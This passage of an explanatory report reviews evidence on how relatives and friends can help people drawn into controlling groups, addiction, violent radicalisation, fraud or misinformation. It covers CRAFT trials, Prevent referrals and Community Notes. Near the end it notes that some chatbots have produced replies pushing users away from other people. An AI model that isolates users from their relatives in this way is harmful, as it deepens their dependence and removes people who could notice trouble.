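There seem to be no randomised trials of exit counselling. The nearest controlled evidence concerns Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT), a programme for relatives of people who refuse treatment for addiction. A therapist meets the relative without the drinker. *The Community-Reinforcement Approach* (Miller, Meyers and Hiller-Sturmhöfel, 1999) describes how the relative learns to make sobriety more rewarding, for instance by spending time with the drinker when he is sober and withdrawing attention when he is drinking. The relative also prepares for moments when the drinker might accept help.

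In the trial that Miller and colleagues describe, 64% of the relatives who received CRAFT got the drinker into treatment, after an average of four or five sessions. The figure was 30% for a planned family confrontation (the Johnson Institute intervention) and 13% for counselling that encouraged relatives to attend Al-Anon, a mutual-support group for drinkers' families. The confrontation figure may be low partly because some families never went through with it.

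Later trials were less impressive. Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues tested CRAFT in 18 ordinary Danish clinics (*Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, 2022). In Sweden, Siljeholm, Edvardsson and colleagues compared CRAFT with another form of counselling for 113 parents of young adults (*Community Reinforcement and Family Training versus counselling for parents*, 2024).

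| Trial | Entered treatment with CRAFT | Entered treatment in comparison groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem drinkers, US (Miller and colleagues) | 64% | 30% confrontation, 13% Al-Anon counselling |
| Problem drinkers, Denmark (Hellum and colleagues) | 29% | 15% CRAFT self-help book |
| Young adults using alcohol or drugs, Sweden (Siljeholm and colleagues) | 33% | 31% counselling |

The Danish difference could easily be chance, since only five people in the self-help group had a drinker who entered treatment, and 40% of relatives did not complete the three-month follow-up. The Swedish researchers stopped recruiting early because they saw no difference. Their comparison programme also took parents' worries seriously and encouraged family activities, so the two kinds of support may have worked equally well. The trial had no group of parents who received nothing, so it also can't rule out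 that both achieved little.

A review of 11 studies cited by Hellum and colleagues found CRAFT about twice as effective as the alternatives. I take this to mean that relatives can influence someone who refuses help, and that coaching them is at least as promising as a planned confrontation. The exact rates don't apply to controlling groups.

Addiction resembles membership of a controlling group in some ways. *Cult membership* (2017), a study based on interviews with 31 former members, notes that both can persist despite the damage they do. In both cases relatives may be tempted to argue constantly or to give up. But a group has a leader who can call a member after a relative has spoken to him and explain why the relative is wrong. A member who leaves may also lose his home and all his friends, while a drinker can enter treatment without losing them. CRAFT also depends on regular contact.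 Parents in the Swedish trial had to be in touch with their son or daughter on at least 40% of days, which would be impossible for many families of people in closed groups.

Gambling may be the closest match to investment fraud, since the person also hopes to win money back. In the CRAFT studies on gambling, fewer than 25% of gamblers entered treatment, the lowest rate for any type of problem studied.

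Relatives should be especially careful about withdrawing attention. If a mother goes quiet whenever her daughter mentions the group, the daughter may get more attention from its members. It would be safer to end a call politely when it turns into a sermon and ring again a few days later.

### The dispute over brainwashing

Defenders of deprogramming justified holding a member by force by claiming that a group can take away her ability to choose. They argued that freedom of religion requires freedom of thought, so a few days of confinement could restore her rights. They could point to groups that hid their identity from recruits and gradually cut members' ties to the outside world. Many former members report serious symptoms, including post-traumatic ones, according to *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse*.

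Barker's figures are strong evidence against the idea that such methods are irresistible or irreversible. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, based on interviews and tests with 50 current and former members, found no evidence of insanity or mental illness in the legal sense. The 50 had volunteered by contacting the researchers, so they may not have been typical. Critics also said that deprogrammers, who isolated people and controlled what they heard, were using the same methods they accused the groups of using.

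Defenders of the idea of mind control reasonably reply that a method can do great harm without working on everyone. A romance fraudster may fail with 96 people out of 100 and still deceive the other four completely. High drop-out rates don't show that the people who stayed chose freely, or that nobody lied to them.

Someone whom a group has deceived or pressured can usually still reconsider, and force would be justified only if they couldn't. The evidence gives families no way to tell that a particular member has lost that ability, and in Langone's survey more than a third of the people whom deprogrammers held went back anyway. "Brainwashing" is also a poor reason to lock someone in a room because, as CREST's *How beliefs may come and go* explains, researchers who still use the word sometimes mean it only as a metaphor for a social process that increases commitment and obedience.

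Families don't need to settle the dispute over brainwashing before they talk to a relative who has joined a controlling group. They are free to ask her questions, offer information and refuse to give money, as they could if she were about to marry someone they distrusted. Religious freedom protects her right to listen to them and still stay in the group. If the group is using violence, holding people against their will or abusing children, families should go to the police, whatever they think about brainwashing. If she seems too ill to make decisions, they need a medical assessment and may need to go to court.

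### Keeping contact or cutting it off

Some families break off contact because they are exhausted or because they hope the loss will make the member reconsider. Nobody seems to have compared the results of this with those of staying in touch. The available evidence favours contact, but it comes mostly from interviews.

In a study of members' families cited by The Open University, people who eventually left said close family bonds outside the group had been important. In *Being in-between*, former members with friends or relatives outside said these relationships could give their lives new meaning when little else did. Similarly, Galanter found that people who joined the Unification Church had weaker outside ties than late dropouts. However, interviews with people who left can't establish how many members with equally devoted families stayed.

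Another reason to keep in touch is that members may leave suddenly. The sociologist James Beckford interviewed 26 former members of the Unification Church, mostly in Britain. Most had suppressed doubts for a long time and then left on impulse, after something such as a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness. Because a family can't predict when a relative will leave, it can help by making sure she always has somewhere to go.

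Cutting off a relative may confirm what the group has told her about outsiders, and it also leaves her more dependent on the group for company and a home. Contact does not have to be frequent to be useful. Even a card at birthdays and Christmas lets her know that someone friendly is still there.

Relatives sometimes have to protect themselves. A brother may need to stop visiting his sister if the group threatens him or tries to recruit his children. The sociologist Janja Lalich (2024) warns that anyone can be drawn in, and advises people to visit only if they feel strong enough to resist. If he stops visiting, he can give his sister a phone number that won't change and tell her she can call it without leaving the group first.

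## Acting on signs of violent radicalisation

Radicalisation is the process of coming to support or take part in political violence, often with encouragement from a recruiter or an online circle. A brother who can't persuade his sister to leave a controlling group can keep in touch and wait, but he has much less time if she starts talking about killing people. Because she may harm strangers, the usual argument for letting adults make their own mistakes no longer applies. Relatives and friends who notice the change have to decide whether to talk to her, ask a counsellor for confidential advice, or go to the authorities.

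### What other people knew before attacks

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned a terrorist attack in the United States or Europe, alone or in an isolated pair. It drew mostly on news reports and court documents. The table compares its results with those of later studies, including one of mass shooters, most of whom were not terrorists.

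| Study | Cases | What other people knew or heard | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert | 119 lone-actor terrorists | The person's extremist ideology | 79% |
| Same study | Same cases | The intention to take part in terrorism (family and friends) | 64% |
| Same study | Same cases | Details of research or preparation | 58% |
| British police files | 49 lone-actor terrorists | A stated desire to hurt others | 73.5% |
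| Same files | Same cases | Some of the planning or preparation | 63.3% |
| European lone actors | Not all of them terrorists with a clear ideology | Any sign given away beforehand | 46% |
| American mass public shootings | 170 attackers | The intention to do harm | 46.5% |

The police-file figures come from *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?* by Gill, Corner and colleagues. The bystanders in those files had typically seen something worrying, such as a colleague looking at a bomb-making manual at work. They didn't know the plan or share the person's aims.

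The European figure is from RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, and the figure for shootings is from *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*. Both figures are lower partly because they count only what attackers gave away, which researchers call leakage. A neighbour can know about someone's ideology for years without hearing a threat. Only 35 of the 79 shooters who disclosed an intention spoke specifically about a mass shooting.

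All these figures could be too high or too low. Journalists seldom report that nobody knew anything, so when press reports don't mention whether anyone knew, researchers who rely on them have to guess. The samples of terrorists also include failed plots, and police are more likely to discover a plot if the plotter has talked. Welner, in a review also titled *Bombing Alone*, objected to including pairs, who may differ from people who act entirely alone.

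Relatives often learn only part of what a person thinks and plans. Rose and Morrison (2021), in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*, examined the court records of 31 Americans inspired by the Islamic State group. They tended to express general support in writing, online and to the public, but more often revealed their intentions and plans aloud, to people they believed were fellow supporters. A mother might therefore see alarming posts but never hear about a planned attack.

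Attackers' ideology also affects who sees or hears their leakage. According to RUSI, friends or family received 45% of the leakage from religiously inspired attackers but only 18% of the leakage from right-wing attackers, who put 41% of theirs online. A sister worried about her brother's far-right views may learn more from his public posts than from talking to him.

### Why the same signs usually lead to nothing

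These studies start with attackers and look back for signs, but a friend who notices a sign doesn't know whether an attack will follow. Most people who show the sign may be harmless, as with secrecy in a new online relationship.

*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. Of these, 22.6% had been aware of someone else's extremist ideology and 7.8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. In a group of 706 who answered more sensitive questions about themselves, 12.8% said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. The respondents came from a paid online panel and don't represent the public exactly, but these signs are far too common to identify terrorists by themselves.

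Suppose a region has a million adults and ten of them are planning an attack, a deliberately high number. If the ten resemble the lone actors in the British police files, about seven of them have said that they want to hurt people. If everyone else resembles the survey respondents, about 128,000 others have said the same. The chance that a friend who says this is planning an attack is therefore roughly one in 18,000, even though attackers are almost six times as likely as other people to say it.

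More specific signs raise the chance a great deal. Suppose five of the seven have also named a target and looked up how to make a bomb, and so have one in 10,000 of the other 128,000 people, because they are boasting, fantasising or writing a thriller. That leaves five attackers and about 13 others, so the chance that someone showing these signs is an attacker is more than one in four. The second set of rates is invented, but it shows why a friend should pay more attention to preparation than to opinions.

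One result in the survey seems to suggest the opposite. Of all respondents, 3.7% said that the person whose ideology they knew about had committed extremist violence, which is about one in six of those who knew of such a person. Terrorism is far rarer than that, so respondents may have counted a fight at a demonstration or thought of somebody they knew only from the news.

A relative doesn't need to think an attack is likely before acting. A private conversation carries little risk, so it makes sense even when the chance of an attack is tiny. A relative who calls the police may lose the person's trust, so that step needs stronger evidence, though far less than certainty when lives are at stake.

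### Friends who notice and hesitate

Friends may be better placed than relatives, clergy or school counsellors to notice early signs of violent radicalisation, according to *Evaluation of a Multi-Faceted, U.S. Community-Based, Muslim-Led CVE Program* (Williams, Horgan and Evans, 2016), a study of a programme for countering violent extremism (CVE). But people were reluctant to ask for help, mainly because they feared the repercussions of telling the police, religious leaders or even family members.

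This work was exploratory and qualitative, and The Psychologist reports that Williams and colleagues wanted others to test the findings by experiment. It also can't show what a frightened friend would do, since people may describe themselves as braver or more loyal than they would be. The practical suggestion is still sensible. Worried friends need reassurance and clear instructions, which a poster telling them to be vigilant doesn't provide.

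The Australian researcher Michele Grossman studied the decision to report in *Community Reporting Thresholds* (2015). Paul Thomas, Grossman and colleagues repeated the study in Britain in 2017. For both studies, the researchers conducted in-depth interviews, several dozen of them in Britain. They asked community members how they would respond to hypothetical cases in which someone close to them was becoming involved in violent extremism, and they also interviewed professionals.

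People in both countries saw reporting as a last resort. They expected to try to talk the person round first, then ask relatives or trusted people in the community for advice. They would usually report out of concern for the person, along with a wish to protect others. They hesitated because they worried about what the authorities would do to someone they loved, how their own community would react, and whether they had misread the signs. Many preferred to speak to someone face to face, often a local police officer, and disliked the idea of an anonymous hotline. They also wanted support and some news of what happened afterwards.

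The order they described is reasonable when a friend has begun to repeat slogans, but dangerous once he has a weapon and a date for an attack, because each conversation with another uncle or imam may take a week. Police forces could shorten the delay by letting people discuss a case without giving a name at first, and by telling them honestly what would happen if they gave one.

### Choosing between talking, counselling and reporting

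A relative who has heard new opinions but no threats can reasonably start by talking to the person. The advice on how to word a warning applies here too, and it also helps to ask directly whether the person has thought about hurting anyone. A man who is angry about a war may be relieved to say no. If he defends attacks on civilians, his sister has a reason to ask for advice, and she hasn't accused him of anything.

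Confidential counselling is a better choice if the conversations are going badly or if the relative can't tell how serious the danger is. A counsellor who has seen many cases can distinguish an ordinary religious conversion from preparation to join an armed group more reliably than a relative who has seen only one.

A relative should call the police at once about signs such as a named target, an attempt to get weapons or explosives, a farewell message, or a ticket to a war zone. The relative should write down what the person said, word for word, and when, save any messages, and tell the police whether the person can get weapons. Searching the person's room or demanding that they hand over a knife could put the relative in danger and prompt the person to act sooner.

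### Family counselling at Hayat

Hayat is a German counselling service for relatives and friends of people drawn towards violent Islamist groups. It opened in Berlin in 2012 and grew out of EXIT-Deutschland, which helps people leave the far right. Families can contact it directly or through a hotline run by Germany's migration office.

On the first call, the counsellor asks what has changed and what worries the family. New clothes, prayers and a refusal to drink may mean only that a son has become religious. Secret travel plans, contempt for everyone outside a small circle and praise for killing are more serious. The counsellor then assesses whether he is a danger to himself or others and finds out which relatives he still trusts.

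The next step is to coach those relatives. Parents often argue about religion or threaten to throw their son out. Counsellors encourage them instead to keep talking to him, take an interest in what he was looking for when he joined and set limits on what they will accept at home. They may also help with a practical problem that makes the group more attractive, such as unemployment or a quarrel with his father. Like CRAFT, the coaching programme for relatives of people who refuse addiction treatment, this approach doesn't require the person himself to agree to anything.

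Counsellors break confidentiality and involve the authorities if they believe there is a concrete danger, such as a planned attack or an imminent departure to join an armed group. A family should ask about this threshold on the first call, before giving names. Otherwise, if the police arrive, a mother who thought she was talking in complete confidence may feel betrayed and warn other families not to call.

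### What follows a Prevent referral

In Britain, a worried relative is more likely to come across Prevent, the government programme that aims to stop people becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), members of the public can read advice on the ACT Early website or ring a national police advice line. Teachers, doctors and other professionals usually check their concern with a colleague responsible for safeguarding, then send a form to the police.

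Specialist officers assess the referral and may close it, suggest another service or pass it to a Channel panel. The local authority chairs the panel, which can include police, social workers, teachers and mental-health staff. The panel can offer mentoring, theological guidance, or help with education and careers. The person, or a parent if the person is under 18, has to consent to the support. If someone refuses it, the police manage any remaining risk. A referral doesn't create a criminal record.

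Hayat works through the family, so it can help parents whose son refuses to talk to officials, but only if they have some influence over him. Channel works with the son directly and can give him a mentor even if his parents can't help, but only after police have assessed him and someone has consented.

SACPA's *Extreme rightwing referrals to Prevent rise 42% amid record anti-terror reporting* (2026) reports 10,293 referrals in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, involving 9,957 people. Referrals were up 39% on the previous year and at their highest since records began. Officials link the sustained increase to the Southport attack of July 2024, in which a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class.

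A minister, Jarvis (2025), reported that Channel panels adopted 1,472 (17%) of the 8,778 referrals made in the year to March 2025. Officials identified no ideology in 56% of the referrals. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts the Channel adoption rate for this group at 7%, or about 400 cases. Right-wing extremism accounted for 42% of Channel cases, the largest share of any type.

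Professionals make many of these referrals, especially when the person is young. Figures from the Children's Commissioner for England show 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025, nearly three in five of them from schools and colleges. The authorities closed 79% without taking them further in the programme. In at least 65% of the cases that came from education, they handed the case back to the school or college. A teacher who makes a referral should therefore expect to go on looking after the pupil, and should plan how to explain the referral to him. A parent should do the same, because they will still be living with him.

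### Do these programmes work?

The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), an audit of Prevent published in November, found evidence that support helped the people who received it. It also praised cooperation on the 159 Channel panels. But the auditors said it was "inherently difficult to prove" that Prevent reduces terrorism, and they couldn't reach a normal conclusion on value for money. Their published summary mentions no comparison with similar people who received no support.

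Prevent Watch, a group that campaigns against Prevent, points out in *National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective* (2026) that the Home Office has done little to evaluate Channel and has delayed some of its own research. That criticism is fair, but the title goes too far, since the auditors did find some evidence of benefit. Nobody has shown how many attacks, if any, Channel's support prevented.

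Channel's effect on terrorist offending is hard to measure. Suppose that 1% of the 1,472 people it adopted would otherwise have committed a terrorist offence within a few years, and that support halves the risk. About seven of them would offend, compared with about 15 in an equally large group without support. That difference could still be due to chance, and no government would withhold support from 1,472 people who raised concern just to measure it.

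Researchers could make a rougher comparison using cases near the threshold. The auditors warn that as panels discuss more borderline cases, decisions may become inconsistent between local authorities. That would be unfair to the people concerned, but it would also create two groups to compare, because some panels would adopt cases that others turned down. The Home Office could follow both groups and compare later arrests, school attendance and contact with extremists. The groups would have to be alike in other ways, and the results would not cover the most dangerous people, whom every panel would adopt.

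The evidence for family counselling is no stronger. In 2017, Germany's migration office published an evaluation of its hotline and partner services, including Hayat. It drew largely on interviews with people involved in the work and had no comparison group of families who received no advice. As with members of controlling groups, some of the young men might have lost interest without any intervention. The closest controlled evidence still comes from trials of CRAFT for addiction.

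### When reports lead nowhere

A report helps only if somebody acts on it. The Southport Inquiry (2026) found that professionals had recognised that the Southport attacker was dangerous from October 2019, almost five years before the murders. Prevent received three referrals about him and sent none to a Channel panel, although the inquiry concluded that it should have sent all three. The police, social services and mental-health staff repeatedly closed his case or passed it on. The inquiry called this a "merry-go-round" and found that no agency had taken responsibility for the risk he posed to others.

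The Southport attacker is not known to have had a recruiter, and he was not a clear fit for a programme designed for terrorism. But a relative or teacher making any kind of report can learn from the case by asking who is now responsible, when that person will ring back, and what new information would change their decision. If the person they reported later buys a knife, the relative should report that too and mention the earlier referral, because the agencies involved in Southport often lost track of old information.

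The inquiry also criticised the attacker's parents. According to DW, they allowed knives and other weapons to be delivered to their home and didn't report his behaviour. The inquiry's chair, Adrian Fulford, says in V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds* that it is "almost certain" the attack would not have happened if the family had shared all its concerns in late July 2024.

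Fulford is probably right in this case, although hindsight makes such judgements easier and three earlier referrals had achieved little. The attacker had bought machetes and made a crude preparation of ricin, a poison, so officers who searched the house would have found much stronger evidence than worrying opinions.

### Trust, fairness and families who share the cause

Many people fear that a report will end a relationship without making anyone safer. A son who learns that his mother rang the police may stop confiding in her, and she may have been the only person who could still influence him. The official guidance *Key principles of Prevent* (2026) nevertheless argues that it is "far better" to receive referrals that prove unfounded than to miss someone who needs support.

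That would be clearly true if an unfounded referral did no harm. But 79% of the children's cases went no further, and if even a small proportion of those children stopped trusting their teachers, the harm could be considerable. Nobody seems to have measured this harm. The guidance is more convincing for specific threats than for vague unease, which is a good reason to offer families a confidential service separate from the police.

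Another objection is that reporting falls unevenly on Muslims. Prevent Watch (2025) argues that the programme stigmatises them, puts lawful expression under surveillance and draws in children who pose no security risk. The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism* notes that others criticise Prevent for being too soft on Islamist extremism.

The referral figures are inconclusive. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports 860 referrals for Islamist extremism in the year to September 2025, or 8% of the total. That looks low given that the Home Office considers Islamist terrorism the main terrorist threat. But LBC reports that 18% of the referrals with a recorded ethnicity concerned Asian people, who made up about 9% of the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census. That comparison is limited because ethnicity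 is missing for almost half of referrals, many British Asians are not Muslim, and people referred to Prevent are younger than the population as a whole.

It would be more useful to know how often each kind of referral turns out to be justified. If teachers refer Muslim pupils on weaker grounds than other pupils, the police probably close a larger share of those cases without action. Evidence that teachers treat pupils equally might not reassure a Muslim father who remembers how the police treated his neighbours, but he might still talk to an independent counsellor or an officer he already knows.

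Some families can't help because they share the ideology. In the survey by Clemmow and colleagues, 4.4% of respondents said a relative had spoken in support of political violence. A counsellor who coached such a relative to stay close to the target could make things worse. Counsellors therefore have good reason to ask about the family's own views early, and to look for someone else who could help, such as an aunt, a football coach or an old friend.

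A parent who shares the ideology can sometimes still help. A father who admires a violent movement may not want his son to die for it or spend 30 years in prison, and a counsellor can start from that concern. But he is unlikely to report his son, and other parents may be too frightened or exhausted to do so. Local Government Lawyer's *Southport Inquiry finds fundamental failure by any organisation or multi-agency arrangement* quotes the inquiry's view that agencies must be ready for parents who are "ill-equipped to address the risks of violent children". A school that has seen a serious threat should therefore report it itself, even if the parents promise to deal with it at home.

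## Correcting false claims among friends and followers

Most false claims that friends repeat are far less serious than a threat of violence, and many appear in public, where anyone can answer them. A reply may change the mind of the person who posted the claim, and it may also change the minds of people who only read the exchange, which researchers call observational correction. The two effects need separate evidence, because readers may learn from a reply that doesn't persuade the poster.

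### What onlookers take from a reply

The American communication researchers Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode have run many of the experiments on onlookers. For *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* (Vraga and Bode, 2021), they showed 1,596 people a simulated Facebook feed in May 2020. In some versions, a user claimed that a hot bath protects against coronavirus, and either another user or the World Health Organization (WHO) replied with a WHO graphic debunking the idea. In others, the graphic appeared as a separate post without the false claim. A control group saw neither. Participants then rated two beliefs on a five-point scale, and most did so again about a week later.

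| Who shared the graphic, and how | "A hot bath raises body temperature", at once | Same belief, a week later | "A hot bath prevents COVID-19", at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User, in a reply | 0.30 lower | 0.21 lower | No clear change |
| WHO, in a reply | 0.46 lower | 0.35 lower | No clear change |
| User, in a separate post | 0.26 lower | No clear change | No clear change |
| WHO, in a separate post | 0.40 lower | 0.29 lower | No clear change |

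The reply did not change belief in the claim the user had posted. Vraga and Bode suggest that there was little left to correct, since 56% of the control group already thought the claim was probably or definitely false. The false post had not raised belief in it either. The belief that did change was not plainly wrong, because Vraga and Bode cite studies in which hot baths raised body temperature by 0.5 to 1°C. The experiment is good evidence that a reply can shift what onlookers think for at least a week, but much weaker evidence that a reply undoes the damage of a false post.

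A meta-analysis of 24 tests of corrections to health misinformation on social media, with 6,086 participants, found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, though selective publication may have inflated it. Another meta-analysis, by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, covered 75 studies of science misinformation in general and found an average effect of 0.11, which could be due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracín (2025) explain in a published reply that they had combined several approaches to correction, so their average is a poor guide to the effect of a comment under a friend's post.

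*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) tested short corrective comments on real Facebook posts about COVID-19 with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. The comments lowered belief in the false posts by between 0.01 and 0.16 on a four-point scale, and only one of the six reductions was clearly larger than chance alone would explain. Many participants hardly believed the claims to begin with, especially in the UK.

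Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of the Crowd*, found a more consistent effect among 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany. Corrective comments made people less likely to believe, like or share false posts in 25 of 29 comparisons. But comments that wrongly called true news false also lowered belief in it, even when the post carried the logo of a respected news outlet. One of these comments just said "Fearmongering". Extra likes made no clear difference. The researchers suspect that people read comments superficially and are swayed by whatever they read last. If so, corrections work partly for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

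### Does it matter who replies?

Margolin, Hannak and Weber (2018) studied Twitter users who answered a false rumour with a link to a fact-checking website. According to a reader's summary of 229 corrections, 1cademy's *Political fact-checking on Twitter* (2021), posters accepted 73% of corrections from people they followed who also followed them, compared with 39% of those from strangers.

Posters replied to 44% of the mutual followers who corrected them and 24% of the strangers. The acceptance rates of 73% for mutual followers and 39% for strangers must cover only posters who replied, because 39% is higher than the share of strangers who got any reply. If both sets of rates apply to the same corrections, about 32 in every 100 corrections from mutual followers led to open acceptance, compared with about 9 in 100 from strangers. These figures leave out posters who changed their minds without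 saying so.

Margolin's explanation, in Cornell University's *Twitter followers use friendships to fight fake news*, is that people don't want to look foolish in front of their friends. That is plausible, but posters accepted corrections most often, 79% of the time, from people who followed them but whom they didn't follow back. They may have barely known these followers.

Other differences could also explain the gap. Mutual followers probably share interests, and they may choose claims that are easier to correct. Users were less likely to accept corrections of political rumours, for example. Twitter's data didn't show when one user started following another, so some posters may have followed the corrector only after a friendly exchange. An earlier study, *Get Back! You Don't Know Me Like That* (Hannak, Margolin and colleagues, 2014), found that strangers tended to correct people with tens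 of thousands of followers, who have more replies to ignore. Users who followed each other had smaller audiences, similar in size to one another's.

Researchers can separate the effect of a social tie from that of everything that usually comes with it by creating ties at random. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, ran 12 Twitter accounts that looked human and politely corrected people who had shared false political articles. Some of these accounts followed the person and liked three of their tweets the day before. Among people who shared the account's apparent politics, this raised the proportion who reacted to the correction by 6.6 percentage points. Hostile reactions rose by 5.2 points, while favourable ones rose by only 1.4, which could be due to chance. A follow and three likes are much weaker than friendship, so the result doesn't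 refute Margolin and colleagues, but it is a reason not to treat a reply as a sign of agreement.

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, studied what people shared after being publicly corrected, apparently using the same experiment. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the quality of the news sources they retweeted fell by about 1% over the next 24 hours. Their retweets also became over 1% more partisan and used about 3% more toxic language. The tweets they wrote themselves did not get worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks that a public correction shifts people's attention from accuracy to something like embarrassment.

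These effects are small, and they concern what people shared next rather than whether they still believed the original claim. Someone could accept a correction, as many did in the study by Margolin and colleagues, and still retweet something worse soon afterward. The corrections behind these effects also came from strangers, so a friend might do better.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), relies on a group rather than one person to correct false claims. Volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X displays a note under a post only if contributors who have tended to disagree with one another agree that it is helpful.

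Once a community note appears on a post, the post spreads less. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* summarises an analysis of 237,180 repost chains, in which notes cut later spread by 61.2% on average and nearly doubled the chance that users would delete the post. A separate analysis, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, reports a 46.1% fall in reposts.

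However, notes often appear after a post's busiest period. If 80% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, cutting the rest by 61% reduces the total by only about 12%. X also shows only a small proportion of the notes volunteers propose. Fact-checking comments from ordinary users usually appear sooner. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 1,841 misleading posts and found that 99.4% had received one before anyone created the note.

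The effect on the people corrected is less encouraging. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review, reports that people tend to post less after receiving a note. But a larger study, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026), compared users who received notes with users who had written similar posts but whose proposed notes never appeared. It followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after each note and found no detectable change overall in how much they posted or how much of it was misleading. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts published 10.2% more after their first note. Their misleading posts seemed to increase by 8.3%, but this could be chance given how many comparisons the researchers made.

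*Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found no meaningful loss of followers for users after Community Notes appeared on 3,516 of their posts. A note may also be easier to accept than a personal reply. In *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging*, Kim, Wang and colleagues found that people corrected by individual users retreated into a narrower range of information, and that Community Notes had less of this effect.

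### When a friend shares a falsehood

If a friend posts that the government will seize everyone's savings next month, only a public reply reaches the people who have already seen the post. Bode and Vraga (2025) argue for public replies on these grounds in *Observed correction*. But the friend may feel humiliated, and the experiment by Mosleh and colleagues gives a small reason to worry about what he will do next.

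A private message spares him embarrassment and lets him delete the post himself, but it doesn't reach his readers. None of these experiments compared private messages with public replies, so the choice depends mostly on how many people have seen the claim and what they might do about it. If the claim could send people to the bank in a panic, it makes sense to message him first and reply publicly if the post is still there an hour later.

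The evidence on linking to a source has shifted. *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media* (Vraga and Bode, 2018) reported an early experiment in which one correction from an ordinary user did not reduce false beliefs, but one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. More recently, neither Altay and colleagues nor Stöckel and colleagues found that adding a fact-check link clearly improved a user's comment. A link is still worth the few seconds it takes, because it lets readers check the claim and finding one makes the person replying check it too. That second check matters because a mistaken correction can also persuade people.

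Offering an alternative explanation also helps. If the rumour about savings began with a real rule about freezing criminals' accounts, the reply should say so, because "that's false" alone leaves the friend wondering what he read. Vraga and Bode recommend this approach and used it in their hot-bath graphic. But people should not repost the false claim to mock it. *Correcting What's True* (Vraga and Bode, 2025) reports that audiences take sharing a story as an endorsement.

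Many people say nothing when they see a false claim. In *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media*, a Malaysian interview study, respondents said they wanted to avoid conflict or thought correcting people was futile, though some would act if the claim affected someone they loved. Silence is reasonable when the claim is trivial, hardly anyone has seen it, or the person who notices it isn't sure of the facts, but it is harder to defend when a friend is about to act on the claim.

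### How much carries over to a private deception

Nearly all these experiments test brief reactions to a single claim. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) notes that research on corrections relies mostly on questionnaires, crowdsourcing and laboratory simulations, and has left real settings largely unexplored. Romance and investment frauds, by contrast, happen in private over months.

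The effect on onlookers is the most likely to apply to fraud, as long as part of the fraud is public. Fraudsters use profiles and advertisements to find new targets, and a comment there reaches people who are not yet attached to anyone and would give up little by believing it. Someone who reads that a trading site refuses withdrawals is in much the same position as the participants in these experiments. But a fraudster may be able to delete the comment or bury it under praise from other accounts. Once the conversation moves to private messages, there are no onlookers to persuade, and Community Notes can't help because a note depends on many people seeing the same post.

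The finding about wrongly "correcting" true news probably carries over too, and helps the manipulator. If strangers' comments can weaken people's belief in a report from a national broadcaster, a fiancé's dismissal can probably weaken the target's belief in a warning from a bank. He would also benefit from people's tendency to be influenced by whatever they read last. A friend might talk to the target on Sunday afternoon, but the manipulator writes that night and every night afterwards. The correction in the hot-bath experiment lasted a week, but nobody was repeatedly arguing against it.

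The advantage of mutual followers on Twitter is a poor guide to how many targets will listen to a friend. There, the corrector had a tie to the poster, while the rumour often came from a website or a stranger. In a romance fraud, the target may feel closest to the person making the false claims. *Infodemics and health misinformation*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that false health claims are harder to correct when they come from family or colleagues than from organisations. As on Twitter, targets may still be more likely to reply to a friend than to a stranger, which would at least keep the conversation open.

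The effect sizes should not carry over at all. A target may have to give up a marriage she has planned, whereas a participant loses nothing by lowering her rating by a third of a point. Disproving one claim also leaves dozens of others in place, and the manipulator can explain away the evidence, as Donnie did when he told Jean Booth that someone was misusing his photos. Even a target who stops believing the claim may make the next payment. Altay and colleagues warn that corrected beliefs are far from certain to change behaviour.

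Suppose a woman posts a picture of her new fiancé, and a friend recognises it from a scam warning. A public comment would alert her other friends but also shame her in front of them, and the fraudster might read it before she does. The friend should ring her instead and show her where else the picture appears. He can also report the fiancé's profile to the platform and warn people on the dating site where the man found her.

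## When a person's main confidant is an AI

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika is a popular app made for this, but people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. The friend who recognised a fiancé's photograph could trace a real picture and report a false profile. If a woman confides in a chatbot instead, she already knows that it is not a man, and her friends have no such picture or profile to act on.

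Most conversations with an AI confidant involve no manipulation. But someone who tells a chatbot what she used to tell her sister gives the sister fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. Some chatbots have also produced replies that push users away from other people.

### How many people rely on one

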